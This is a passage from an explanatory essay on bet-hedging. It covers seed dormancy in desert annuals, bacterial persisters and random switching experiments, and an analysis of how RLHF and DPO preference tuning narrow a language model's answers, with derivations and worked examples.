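Here $n_t$ is the density of seeds in year $t$, $g$ is the fraction that germinates, and $K_t$ is the number of seeds each germinating plant would produce without competitors. New and dormant seeds survive to the next autumn with probabilities $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$. The constant $a$ sets how strongly seedlings reduce one another's yield. Setting $a = 0$ gives a version of Cohen's model.

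Competition increases the advantage of dormancy. In the earlier seed example, the best germination fraction is 35% while the population is growing, but growth eventually leads to crowding. If crowding cuts the yield in good years from 4 seeds to about 3.2, the population only just replaces itself and the best fraction falls to 30%.

Gremer and Venable found that the model with competition came closer to the observed germination fractions. They conclude that dormancy lets seeds escape competition as well as bad weather. A model based only on weather would therefore overstate how much of the dormancy is insurance.

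When plants compete, the best fraction for one plant depends on what the others do, so the researchers look for an evolutionarily stable fraction, which no rare newcomer with a different fraction can displace. In the 2016 study, Gremer and colleagues let a newcomer compete with an established population for 1,500 simulated years, drawing each year's conditions at random from the real record. If the newcomer had the higher geometric mean growth, its fraction became the new standard. They repeated this until no newcomer could do better.

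The stable germination fraction was below 100% for all 12 species. The correlation between predicted and observed fractions was 0.65, so the model accounts for a bit under half of the variation between species. Plants often held back more seeds than the model predicted.

Cuello and colleagues added rainfall to the model in their 2019 study of ten species. For a given amount of rain, they estimated the chance that a species reproduces and the number of seeds it leaves if it does. The predictions explained 69% of the variation in observed germination (on a transformed scale), though they were also usually too high. The survival of dormant seeds mattered most, because a plant loses less by waiting when its seeds are safer in the soil. Species that were better at reproducing in dry years germinated more of their seeds, and species that benefited most from wet years germinated fewer.

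### Following cues and spreading risk

Real germination fractions change from year to year, possibly in response to useful cues. Gremer and colleagues found that all 12 species tended to germinate more of their seeds in years when seedlings went on to produce more offspring. The relationship was statistically significant in seven.

To test whether this responsiveness helps, they simulated competition between plants that followed the recorded germination fraction for each year and plants that always germinated the average fraction. The responsive plants could invade a population of fixed ones in nine of the 12 species, but not in *Vulpia octoflora* or either species of *Erodium*. The *Erodium* result may be due to the plants' high average germination, about two thirds of their seeds. A plant that varies around that average will sometimes germinate nearly all its seeds, and a single failure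 in such a year greatly lowers the geometric mean.

Gremer and colleagues also simulated a plant with perfect foresight, which germinates all its seeds in years when germinating is better than waiting and none in other years. The last column of the table gives this plant's yearly growth factor when it is rare and competes with plants that vary as the real ones do. A factor of 1 would mean that perfect foresight brings no advantage. The survival figures come from Cuello and colleagues' 2019 study.

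| Species | Average germination fraction | Yearly survival of dormant seeds | Growth factor of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evax multicaulis* | 9% | 83% | 2.34 |
| *Schismus barbatus* | 19% | 51% | 2.35 |
| *Eriophyllum lanosum* | 33% | 53% | 1.53 |
| *Stylocline micropoides* | 39% | 46% | 1.78 |
| *Pectocarya recurvata* | 43% | 63% | 1.46 |
| *Plantago patagonica* | 48% | 55% | 1.49 |
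| *Plantago insularis* | 54% | 60% | 1.49 |
| *Erodium cicutarium* | 66% | 43% | 2.38 |
| *Monoptilon bellioides* | 67% | 27% | 1.07 |
| *Erodium texanum* | 69% | 58% | 2.60 |

*Monoptilon*'s germination timing is close to perfect, since foresight would add only about 7% a year. Its dormant seeds rarely last long, so they provide little reserve. *Evax* is at the other extreme. Most of its dormant seeds survive, very few germinate each year, and a perfect forecaster would more than double annually in competition with it. The species in between don't follow this pattern as closely. The forecaster chooses with hindsight, so no real plant could match it, but the gap between them gives an upper limit on the value of better cues.

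Within a season, seeds also germinate in separate batches after separate rains, which may be a week or several months apart. Gremer and colleagues ran the same tests on the share of seedlings in the first batch. Responsive plants could invade fixed ones in all 12 species, but timing within a season mattered much less than germinating in the right year. Perfect foresight added at most 28% a year within a season, compared with 160% between years.

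Gremer and colleagues conclude that the plants combine plasticity with bet-hedging, as Cohen's model with an imperfect forecast predicts.

### Dormancy as a substitute for spreading within a season

A seed that germinates after the first rain has longer to grow, but a dry spell may kill it before the next rain. A plant could insure against this by having some of its seeds wait for a later rain in the same season. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) models how spreading germination within a season interacts with dormancy from one year to the next.

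Their simplest model has three kinds of year. In bad years, no seedling reproduces. In late years, early seedlings die but late ones leave $Y$ seeds each. In early years, all seedlings survive, and the early ones leave $c$ times as many seeds as the late ones. If there are no bad years and a fraction $\rho$ of years are early, the best share of early seedlings is

$$p_e^* = \frac{c\rho - 1}{c - 1}\cdot\frac{s(1-G) + GY}{GY}$$

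where $G$ is the fraction of seeds that germinate each year and $s$ is the survival of dormant seeds. The formula applies when $c\rho$ is above 1 and the result is no more than 100%.

ten Brink and colleagues use $c = 3$, $Y = 5$ and $s = 0.9$. Suppose that half the years are early. If every seed germinates each year, 25% of seedlings should be early. If only a fifth of the seeds germinate, the figure rises to 43%, and if only a tenth do, to 66%. The dormant seeds already protect the lineage against a late year, so the seeds that do germinate can take more risk.

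The substitution works in only one direction. Late seedlings do not help in a year that is bad throughout, and they leave fewer seeds than early ones in an early year. A plant that spreads its germination within the season therefore needs more dormancy than before. Oddly, this implies that when wholly bad years become more common, plants should evolve more dormancy and then spread their germination less within each season. Ten Brink and colleagues also found that if early seedlings take space or water from later ones, competition favours early germination so strongly that dormancy evolves even when every year is suitable for reproduction.

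The data from the Tumamoc Hill species do not clearly support this. If dormancy replaces spreading germination out within the season, species with more dormant seeds should germinate earlier. In the 2016 data, the species that germinated earlier tended to have *fewer* dormant seeds, although the trend was weak and could be due to chance. The species also differ in how they grow and survive drought, which could hide the effect.

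### Less rain and less reliable rain

If the right amount of dormancy depends on the odds of a good year, it should change with the climate. Cuello, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Precipitation Regimes Influence Optimal Germination Strategies*, simulated ten of the Sonoran species under lower average rainfall and under more variable rainfall. They then let each species switch immediately to the best germination fraction for the new conditions, which is faster than it could evolve.

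Both changes reduced the populations, and lower average rainfall did more harm than greater variability. Switching to the new best fraction helped only slightly, and only for small to moderate changes in rainfall. This is probably because changing the fraction cannot replace the seeds that the plants no longer produce. In the seed example, if the yield in a good year falls from 4 seeds to 3, the best fraction drops from 35% to 29%. A lineage that keeps the old fraction then shrinks by 2.3% a year, and one that switches still shrinks by 1.8%.

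The most resilient species were those whose dormant seeds survived well and those that could exploit unusually wet years. Ortiz-Ross writes in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, an account of the research, that "the hedge is only as good as the safety it brings".

### *Clarkia* and the limits of a long record

Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals* (Clauss and Venable, 2000) compared populations of *Plantago insularis*. *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns of a Winter Annual Plant* (Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison, of 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, a Californian wildflower whose reproductive success varies a lot from year to year. It used 15 years of population records and three years of field germination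 experiments.

The results were much less favourable to bet-hedging. Dormancy raised long-term growth in only a minority of the populations. The model's best germination fractions were two to five times higher than the observed ones, and populations that faced greater risks did not germinate fewer of their seeds. The mismatch is serious because, in the seed example, a lineage that germinates half the best fraction grows by 3.6% a year instead of 7.8%. Selection should act against that much dormancy if the model correctly estimates how much it slows growth.

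Siegmund and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging alone cannot explain the plant's dormancy and that other forces must also be acting. Competition is an obvious candidate, since their model leaves it out and including it improved the predictions for the Sonoran species. Competition might account for some of the gap in the amount of dormancy, but the missing relationship with risk is harder to explain. *Clarkia* populations vary in how much they germinate and leave many seeds in the ground, but neither fact turned out to be good evidence that they hedge by the right amount.

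The Sonoran plants are also more cautious than the models predict, though their predictions fit much better. Gremer and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Some years may be too cold or dry for the seeds to germinate at all, whereas the model assumes they always can. Genes or development may prevent a plant from reaching the best germination fraction. The plants may also have evolved to survive disasters too rare to appear in a 30-year record.

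Even without rare disasters, 30 years is a short time for estimating a risk. Suppose 15 of 30 recorded years were good. The true chance of a good year could easily be 41% or 59%, since sampling error alone is about nine percentage points. In the seed example, the best germination fraction would be 24% in the first case and 47% in the second. An ecologist who observed a fraction of 30% could not tell whether it was too low or too high.

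Field counts also don't show whether a single genotype hedges, because they measure the germination fraction of a population, which could contain some genotypes that germinate readily and others that wait. Gremer and colleagues mention unpublished observations that the seeds of individual plants vary in a similar way, which makes hedging by single genotypes more plausible. With microbes, researchers can start a population from one cell and set the odds of a bad generation.

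## Laboratory evidence from microbes

In 1944, the bacteriologist Joseph Bigger found that penicillin killed all but a few cells in a culture of staphylococci. He called the survivors persisters. When the penicillin was gone, they grew into a new population that was as sensitive to the drug as the old one. As Kaldalu, Hauryliuk and Tenson (2016) explain in *Persisters*, the new population also contains the same share of persisters as the original. A single genotype therefore produces both kinds of cell, which counts of desert seedlings could not establish.

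Persisters survive an antibiotic but generally multiply only after it has gone, and a second dose kills most of their descendants. Resistant bacteria, by contrast, can multiply while the drug is present, and their descendants inherit the ability. Biologists also distinguish persistence from tolerance, in which the drug kills the whole population more slowly. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of persisters in natural populations at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100.

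An antibiotic exposes every cell in a culture to the same risk at once. Persisters, which aren't growing, could be a hedge against this risk. They add nothing to the population in good times but may be the only survivors afterwards. They could also simply be cells that have malfunctioned.

### Watching persisters survive

In 2004, Nathalie Balaban and colleagues followed individual *E. coli* cells before, during and after antibiotic treatment. They trapped the bacteria in narrow grooves under a microscope, so each cell's descendants formed a line whose length showed how fast they were growing. After several divisions they added ampicillin, a relative of penicillin that mainly kills growing cells. Five hours later they washed out the drug, waited to see which cells would start dividing again, and traced those cells back through the earlier images. The survivors had stopped growing before the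 drug was added.

Ordinary *E. coli* produces too few persisters for this method, so the researchers used a mutant called *hipA7*. About 1% of its cells are persisters, according to *Eradication of Drug-Tolerant Mycobacterium tuberculosis 2022*. Balaban and colleagues found that the ordinary strain's share was more than a thousand times smaller, which makes it less than about 1 in 100,000.

Even 1% persisters is enough to change the outcome of treatment. In the mutant, the number of normal cells fell to 37% of its previous level every 25 minutes, while the number of persisters took six hours to fall by the same proportion. If a million cells included 10,000 persisters, a five-hour treatment would leave about six normal cells and more than 4,000 persisters.

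When the researchers moved cells from a crowded, starved culture to fresh food, most started growing after about 40 minutes, but the persisters took about 14 hours on average. Starvation had produced these persisters, and the mutant made hardly any more while it was growing. A second mutant, *hipQ*, produced persisters continuously during growth, and these persisters kept dividing at about a tenth of the normal speed. Ordinary *E. coli* appeared to have both kinds of persister.

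Balaban and colleagues described all of this with a model of two states. If $n$ is the number of normal cells and $p$ the number of persisters, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \mu_n n - a n + b p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \mu_p p + a n - b p$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\mu_p$ are the growth rates of the two kinds (negative when the drug is killing them), $a$ is the rate at which normal cells become persisters and $b$ is the rate at which persisters become normal again. The rates $a$ and $b$ play the same part as the germination fraction in Cohen's model.

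Later work shows that a reserve of dormant cells only partly explains why some bacteria survive antibiotics. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters* points out that much of the earlier research used the *hipA7* mutant because persisters are so common in it, and a mutant may not represent ordinary bacteria well. Stojowska-Swędrzyńska, Laskowska and Kuczyńska-Wiśnik (2026), in *Molecular Basis of Persister Awakening and Lag-Phase Recovery in Escherichia coli*, describe an experiment in which about 20% of persisters came from cells that had been dividing rapidly. The title of Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues' 2025 study, *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, also indicates that cells can survive an antibiotic in more than one way.

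### Random switching or sensing

Instead of keeping some cells asleep as insurance, bacteria could wait until they detect a threat. The physicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared the two strategies mathematically in 2005. In their model, conditions change at random times, and a different form of cell grows fastest in each condition. A population that senses its surroundings switches to the right form after every change, while one that switches at random always has a few cells in each of the other forms. After a change, the few that suit the new conditions outgrow the rest.

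Microbial populations that sense their environment and those that switch forms at random both lose some growth while adjusting to a change. Sensing also slows growth all the time, because every cell has to maintain the machinery for it. Random switching needs no such machinery, but some cells are always switching to forms that are wrong for the present conditions.

The best rate of random switching balances this continual loss against the delay after a change. Take the simplest case, in which two conditions alternate, each lasts $\tau$ hours on average, and cells in the right form have a growth rate higher by $\Delta$ than cells in the wrong one. If cells switch at a rate of $H$ per hour, the growth lost over one spell of constant conditions, on a logarithmic scale, is about

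$$H\tau + \ln\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{2H}\right)$$

The first term is the loss of cells to the wrong form. The second is the delay, which is longer when fewer cells are ready for the change. For small $H$, the sum is lowest when $H = 1/\tau$. A cell should therefore switch forms about as often as conditions change.

The table shows this calculation for cells that grow at a rate of 1 per hour in the right form (doubling every 42 minutes) and not at all in the wrong one. The last column gives the largest share of its growth that a population could give up for a sensor and still do better than by switching at random, assuming the sensor works perfectly and cells respond at once.

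| Average time between changes | Best switching rate | Share of cells in the wrong form | Most that a sensor can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10% of cells per hour | 9% | 26% of growth |
| 100 hours | 1% of cells per hour | 1% | 4.9% of growth |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% of cells per hour | 0.1% | 0.7% of growth |

Random switching works better than sensing when changes are rare, because a sensor uses resources all the time but helps only when conditions change. Keeping a small reserve of cells uses less. If the reserve is ten times smaller, the delay after a change increases only by the time those cells take to multiply tenfold, so a tiny minority is enough when there is a long time between changes.

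With more than two possible conditions, the population also has to divide its reserve among forms. Kussell and Leibler found that the rate of switching to each form should be proportional to the chance that the condition it suits comes next. If heat follows the present conditions 70% of the time and acid 30%, then 70% of the switching cells should take the heat-resistant form. This is probability matching, which was a poor policy for Cooper's rabbits because a rabbit with the wrong coat still did fairly well. It works here because conditions last a long time. As *When to wake up?* explains, differences in growth rate compound exponentially, so by the end of a long spell the cells that started in the right form far outnumber all the others.

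Even with perfect matching, a population that can't sense what is coming grows less than one that can. The growth it loses per change equals the entropy of the next condition. In the 70/30 case, the population ends each spell 46% smaller than it would if it could sense the next condition. If it divided its reserve equally instead, it would lose a further 8%. That extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true odds and the odds implied by the switching rates, the same measure used in the KL penalty in preference tuning. A sensing population avoids both losses, so a sensor is more valuable when the future is more uncertain.

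The model assumes that each spell lasts long enough for the population to settle into a stable mixture, so it doesn't cover very rapid changes. It also compares two extremes, whereas real bacteria can combine them. Stojowska-Swędrzyńska and colleagues report that the scattered waking times of persisters, which biologists first interpreted as random bet-hedging, also depend on food. *E. coli* persisters wake quickly when given glucose and more slowly when given gluconate, a poorer source of energy. They appear to use a cue when one is available, as the desert annuals do.

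### Evolving a random switch

Kussell and Leibler modelled when natural selection should favour random switching. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues tested whether selection can produce such switching in a strain that lacks it. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium whose colonies look different on a plate depending on how its cells live.

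The researchers started 12 lines of bacteria from the same ancestor and put them through 16 rounds of selection, alternating between still and shaken flasks of broth. In each round, they kept transferring the bacteria to fresh broth until some cells formed colonies that looked different from the round's starting type. They picked one of these new colonies to start the next round in the other kind of flask and discarded everything else, so the common type left no descendants, however well it grew. Each line had a matching control line, from which the researchers always picked colonies that looked like the ancestor's.

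Most of the lines survived by acquiring a new mutation in each round. But in two of the 12, a genotype evolved whose cells switched rapidly and at random between having a sticky outer capsule and lacking one. This genotype could produce both translucent and opaque colonies, so whichever type the researchers rejected, some of the other was already present. The genotype lasted for the remaining seven rounds in both lines. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines.

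Beaumont and colleagues then tested whether the switching genotypes had survived because they switched. They put one of these genotypes through the same regime again, but this time did not count its two usual colony types as new. Other mutants replaced it every time, so it had not survived earlier simply by growing better.

The researchers also found the mutation responsible. The switching genotype from one line had nine mutations, the last of which changed a single letter in a gene called *carB*. Adding this change to the immediate ancestor made it switch, and reversing it in the switching genotype stopped the switching. The earlier mutations also mattered. When the researchers repeated one round of selection, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations that started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that started from the original strain. The *carB* mutation caused switching in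 the original strain too, but it made those cells less fit, whereas it made the immediate ancestor fitter in still broth.

This last result means that the mutation probably first became common because it improved growth in that round. Its value as a hedge explains only why it lasted.

The regime was also unusually favourable to hedging. The researchers discarded every cell of the common type, and no cell could detect which type they would reject. Starting each round from a single colony also removed the usual disadvantage of producing the wrong form, because the switchers did not have to compete with faster-growing strains that had survived the previous round. Beaumont and colleagues say such strains would otherwise have eliminated the switchers. They compare their regime to an immune system, which comes to attack the form of a microbe that it meets most often. A microbe facing an immune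 system is under a threat that responds to what it does, which is harsher than weather that varies at random.

### Waking times that match the treatment

Antibiotics can also select for dormant cells. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (2014), Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues exposed *E. coli* to ampicillin every day for three, five or eight hours. The bacteria grew overnight between treatments, according to Akst's *Evolving Antibiotic Tolerance*. National Geographic reports that after ten cycles, the bacteria exposed for three hours took 3.5 hours to start growing, those exposed for five hours took 5.1 hours, and those exposed for eight hours took 10 hours.

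*Antibiotic tolerance facilitates evolution of resistance* (2017) explains that mutations had lengthened the bacteria's delay before growth without changing the concentration of ampicillin needed to stop cells that were already growing. The bacteria survived only while they were dormant and had not become resistant.

The ten-hour delay may have done the microbes little harm, though it looks too long for an eight-hour treatment. *When to wake up?* finds that the balance between waking too early and too late changes little over a range of delays.

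Fridman and colleagues treated their cells on a fixed schedule, so their result differs from bet-hedging, though the two are sometimes grouped together. When every exposure lasts five hours, the cells do best if they all stay dormant for slightly longer than that, and variety has no value. The experiment shows that a population can adjust to the timing of a threat without sensing it. Cells that became active too early died, so selection favored genotypes whose dormancy matched the length of the treatment. Kussell and Leibler's optimal switching rates depend on the same process, in which selection over many generations substitutes for information that no individual cell has.

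Selection can also change how many persisters a strain produces. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues cite experiments in which two or three cycles of antibiotics raised the number of persisters by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in less than five days. When the antibiotics stop, the number falls much more slowly, over hundreds or thousands of generations.

### Fifty thousand generations without antibiotics

If persisters are insurance against disasters, bacteria that never face a disaster should eventually stop producing them. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues tested this using an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. Twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from nearly identical ancestors, live in flasks with a little glucose and no antibiotics. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. The populations took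 about 22 years to reach 50,000 generations.

Mathé-Hubert and colleagues took one strain from each of 11 populations at generation 50,000, and two from the twelfth, which had split into two coexisting types. They exposed these strains and their ancestors to ampicillin or ciprofloxacin, antibiotics from different families, for five hours. They then estimated the number of survivors from how quickly each culture grew back.

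In 11 of the 12 populations, the number of persisters did not differ significantly from the ancestors' for either drug. In the other, the split population, one of the two types had fewer persisters against ciprofloxacin, though not against ampicillin, and the difference was already present at generation 11,000. This type feeds on acetate, a waste product that remains after the glucose is gone. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues suggest that it keeps growing while the other type starves, so dormancy is less useful to it.

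Although the difference was not significant, the number of persisters had probably risen in some populations and fallen in others, with no general decline. When the researchers compared the evolved strains with one another, which gave them more statistical power, strains from three populations had more persisters against ciprofloxacin than strains from some of the others.

How surprising this is depends on how much persisters slow the population's growth. Suppose that 1 cell in 100,000 is a persister and does not divide. A mutant that produces no persisters would have an advantage of about 0.001% per generation. If it started as 1% of the population, it would make up only 1.6% after 50,000 generations, so selection would hardly have begun to remove persisters. If 1 cell in 1,000 were a persister, the same mutant would go from 1% to 99% in about 9,000 generations. The experiment was therefore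 long enough for selection to eliminate persisters if they were this common, but perhaps not if they were much rarer.

The flasks are not free of stress either, because the bacteria run out of food every day. This famine is predictable, so it should not favour random dormancy, but Mathé-Hubert and colleagues say its effect needs further study.

### Persisters as mistakes

*Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus* (Johnson and Levin, 2013) proposes a simpler explanation for persisters that have no obvious use. It suggests that many kinds of errors in a cell's growth and division can stop it growing for a while, and that the cell survives if an antibiotic arrives during that time. The paper calls this the "Persistence as Stuff Happens" hypothesis and compares persistence to mutation, which is inevitable even though evolution can change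 how often it occurs.

Researchers tested *Staphylococcus aureus* with four antibiotics. The share of cells that survived depended on the drug and its concentration, which suggests that no single persister state protects against everything. The share also varied greatly between cultures treated in the same way. They found no survivors in samples from some cultures but counted more than 100 colonies in samples from others. A dose of one antibiotic too low to stop growth substantially increased the number of cells that later survived a strong dose of a different one.

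The effect of the weak dose fits the error hypothesis, since a stressed cell should make more errors. But an adaptive response to danger would produce the same result, because a weak dose is also a good warning of a stronger one.

Genetic searches provide better evidence that persisters arise from errors. Kaldalu and colleagues report that researchers have screened large collections of mutants without finding one that produces no persisters. The genes that change the number of persisters mostly serve other functions, such as metabolism or general stress responses. Biologists have found mutants of spore-forming bacteria that cannot make spores, as one would expect if evolution had built a special pathway for making them, but persistence seems to have no such pathway.

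This doesn't rule out a benefit. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2016), in *Stochasticity in the Genotype-Phenotype Map*, simulated simple networks of interacting molecules that settle at random into one of two states. These networks kept producing both kinds of cell even after mutations to individual genes or to the network itself. A useful random switch could therefore also be hard to break. In their model, the network's structure could also slow the loss of bet-hedging in a constant environment, preserving it until the next rare catastrophe. That could explain the persisters in Lenski's flasks, whether they began as a hedge or an accident.

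Other findings are harder to explain if persisters are only mistakes. Some persister cells actively pump antibiotics out, which a cell that had merely broken down would be unlikely to do. Repeated treatment greatly increased the number of persisters, which shows that selection can act on it. The number was also lower in the acetate-feeding strain, so the usual level is not an unavoidable minimum. The results from Lenski's populations also differed from what Mathé-Hubert and colleagues expected if persisters were errors. Six of the 12 populations had evolved high mutation rates. Since many different mutations can increase persistence, these six should have accumulated more persisters, but they had not.

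The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because errors may explain why there are any persisters at all, while selection by antibiotics, starvation or other stresses may explain why one strain has many more than another. The evidence does not support treating every persister as part of an evolved strategy. Kreft, Plugge and colleagues (2017), in *From Genes to Ecosystems in Microbiology*, list both bet-hedging and sub-optimality among the consequences of differences between cells.

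Field researchers could measure only how well a plant's dormancy fitted the weather it happened to face. Beaumont and colleagues controlled the selection themselves, and random switching evolved only in lines where they kept rejecting the common type. This is much more direct evidence that changing selection can cause hedging to evolve, but they did not test whether the bacteria switched at the best rate, which Simons's highest grade of evidence requires. Unlike the desert plants, Lenski's populations kept their variety for 50,000 generations in conditions that gave it no obvious use. So even when a single genotype reliably produces several forms, the variety may be left over from the past or may never have had a purpose.

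## What the theory implies for a language model

Preference tuning changes a model's answers much as natural selection changes a population in a constant environment. Answers that more people prefer become more probable, and an answer preferred by a modest majority can end up with nearly all of the probability. In a constant environment, a lineage gains nothing by keeping other forms in reserve. But varied answers may be useful when a model has limited information about what its users value, depending on which of the conditions for bet-hedging also hold for language models.

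### Why preference tuning narrows the answers

RLHF looks for the response probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average score from the reward model. The second is the KL penalty, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for response $y$ and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best probabilities. They have to sum to one, so the derivation adds a term $\lambda\left(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\right)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

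$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tuning therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that scores one point more than another has its odds multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

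The scores themselves come from people's choices. Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between the two scores, so that a share $p$ corresponds to $e^{r(y)-r(y')}=p/(1-p)$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the formula for the best probabilities. For two responses, the result is

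$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, which is odds of 4 to 1. A penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. A model that began with the two responses equally likely ends up giving $y$ 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for DPO. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

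Ten generations of selection would have the same effect if each response reproduced in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. A slight majority needs more generations, or a smaller penalty, to dominate. At a penalty of 0.1, a 51/49 split of preferences becomes 60/40, but at 0.01 it becomes 98/2. The starting model makes little difference when the majority is clear. Even if it gave the minority's response 99 times out of 100, tuning on the 80/20 preferences at a penalty of 0.1 would make it give the majority's response 99.99% of the time.

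Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the narrowing. This seems odd at first, since without any penalty the best policy would be to give only the top-scoring response. Their argument is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the output entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_0)$, the cross-entropy, is larger when the new model gives responses that the starting model found unlikely. A developer who raised $\beta$ to 1 to preserve the 80/20 split would also tie the model ten times as tightly to its old habits, and so lose much of the benefit of tuning.

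They propose giving the entropy term its own weight, $\alpha$. The best probabilities for two responses are then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Ordinary tuning is the case where $\alpha=\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model matches the 80/20 split if the starting model gave the two responses equal probability. If the starting model favoured the minority's response 99 to 1, the majority's share would fall only to 72%.

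Matching the split makes sense only if the split reflects what people want. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. If everyone wants the same response and raters sometimes click on the wrong one, then amplifying the majority corrects the mistakes, as a majority vote would. The reward model receives the same data whether 70% of people firmly want A or everyone leans slightly towards it.

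### Does expected reward cause the collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the reward term instead. They study an idealised model that learns by small steps to maximise its expected reward, with no penalty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, which is its score minus the current average score. Then

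$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The probabilities on the right create a feedback loop. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B both score 1 while C scores 0. The average score is 0.9, so A and B have the same advantage of 0.1. But training pushes A up with a strength of 0.06 and B with only 0.03, because the model produces A twice as often. A gains on B although it scores no better, and the gain makes the next push stronger.

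This describes how training proceeds and doesn't imply that expected reward is higher after the collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when several responses are equally good, every mixture of them has the same expected reward. The KL penalty determines which mixture is optimal. As the penalty weakens, the ideal optimum eliminates C but keeps A and B at their original ratio of two to one.

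According to Dymetman, real models can still collapse because a neural network cannot reproduce this ideal mixture exactly. It has to trade accuracy in the ratio of A to B against the chance of producing C, and a weak penalty makes avoiding C much more important. The easiest way to avoid C may be to produce only a few safe responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that even the optimum is often concentrated when the penalty is weak or the scores are equal. For instance, if two responses score equally but the starting model rarely gives one of them, that response stays rare in the optimum.

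The disagreement is partly about emphasis. The reward pushes the model towards one answer and the penalty counteracts this, but at the usual settings the penalty is too weak to preserve the proportions found among people. The formulas describe where tuning leads, but not every model gets there, because developers stop training early or mix in other rewards.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each response's score by the model's current probability of giving it, which removes the feedback loop. The model then ends up giving each response in proportion to its score. If the score is the share of users a response satisfies, and A satisfies 70% and B satisfies 30%, the model gives A 70% of the time. This is probability matching, which Slocum and colleagues' method also produces at $\alpha=1$. This doesn't establish whether probability matching would be good for users.

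### When users want different things

Suppose that 70% of users want answer A and 30% want answer B. Each asks once, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. If the model gives A with probability $x$, the share of users who get what they want is

$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x$$

As with the condolences, always giving A satisfies 70% of users. Matching satisfies only 58%, though it sometimes serves the minority. Tossing a coin satisfies 50%.

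The B-users may care more about getting the right answer. If it is worth $w$ times as much to a B-user as to an A-user, the total becomes $0.7x+0.3w(1-x)$. This is still a straight line in $x$, so no mixture does better than the better of the two fixed answers. The model should always give A if $w$ is below 7/3 and always give B if it is above.

Risk aversion doesn't strengthen the case for mixing either, provided there are many users. With a million users, the number satisfied by either fixed answer is almost certain, so there is almost no risk for mixing to reduce. The same was true in Cohen's seed example when thousands of sites had independent weather.

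### When one answer is right for everyone

The result changes if the developer thinks one answer is right for all users, with a 70% chance that it is A and a 30% chance that it is B. The total benefit $b$, as a share of what is possible, is $x$ if A is right and $1-x$ if B is right. The average of $b$ is the same as before, so always giving A still maximises it, but doing so now carries a 30% chance that every user gets the wrong answer.

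A developer might consider that outcome worse than its average suggests, and count the first users helped for more than the last. If the value of the total benefit is its square root, the developer maximises $0.7\sqrt{x}+0.3\sqrt{1-x}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2=\frac{49}{9}$$

so the best share of A is 49/58, or about 84%. If the value is the logarithm of the benefit, the best share is 70%, as in Kelly's rule.

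In each case, the odds in the best mixture are 7/3 raised to some power, and the tuning formula has the same form. The last column of the table gives the KL penalty that would produce each mixture if 70% of labellers preferred A and the starting model gave the two answers equally often.

| How total benefit $b$ counts | Best share of A | Penalty $\beta$ that gives the same share |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 100% | Approaching 0 |
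| $b^{0.9}$ | 99.98% | 0.1 |
| $\sqrt{b}$ | 84% | 0.5 |
| $\ln b$ | 70% | 1 |
| $-1/b$ | 60% | 2 |

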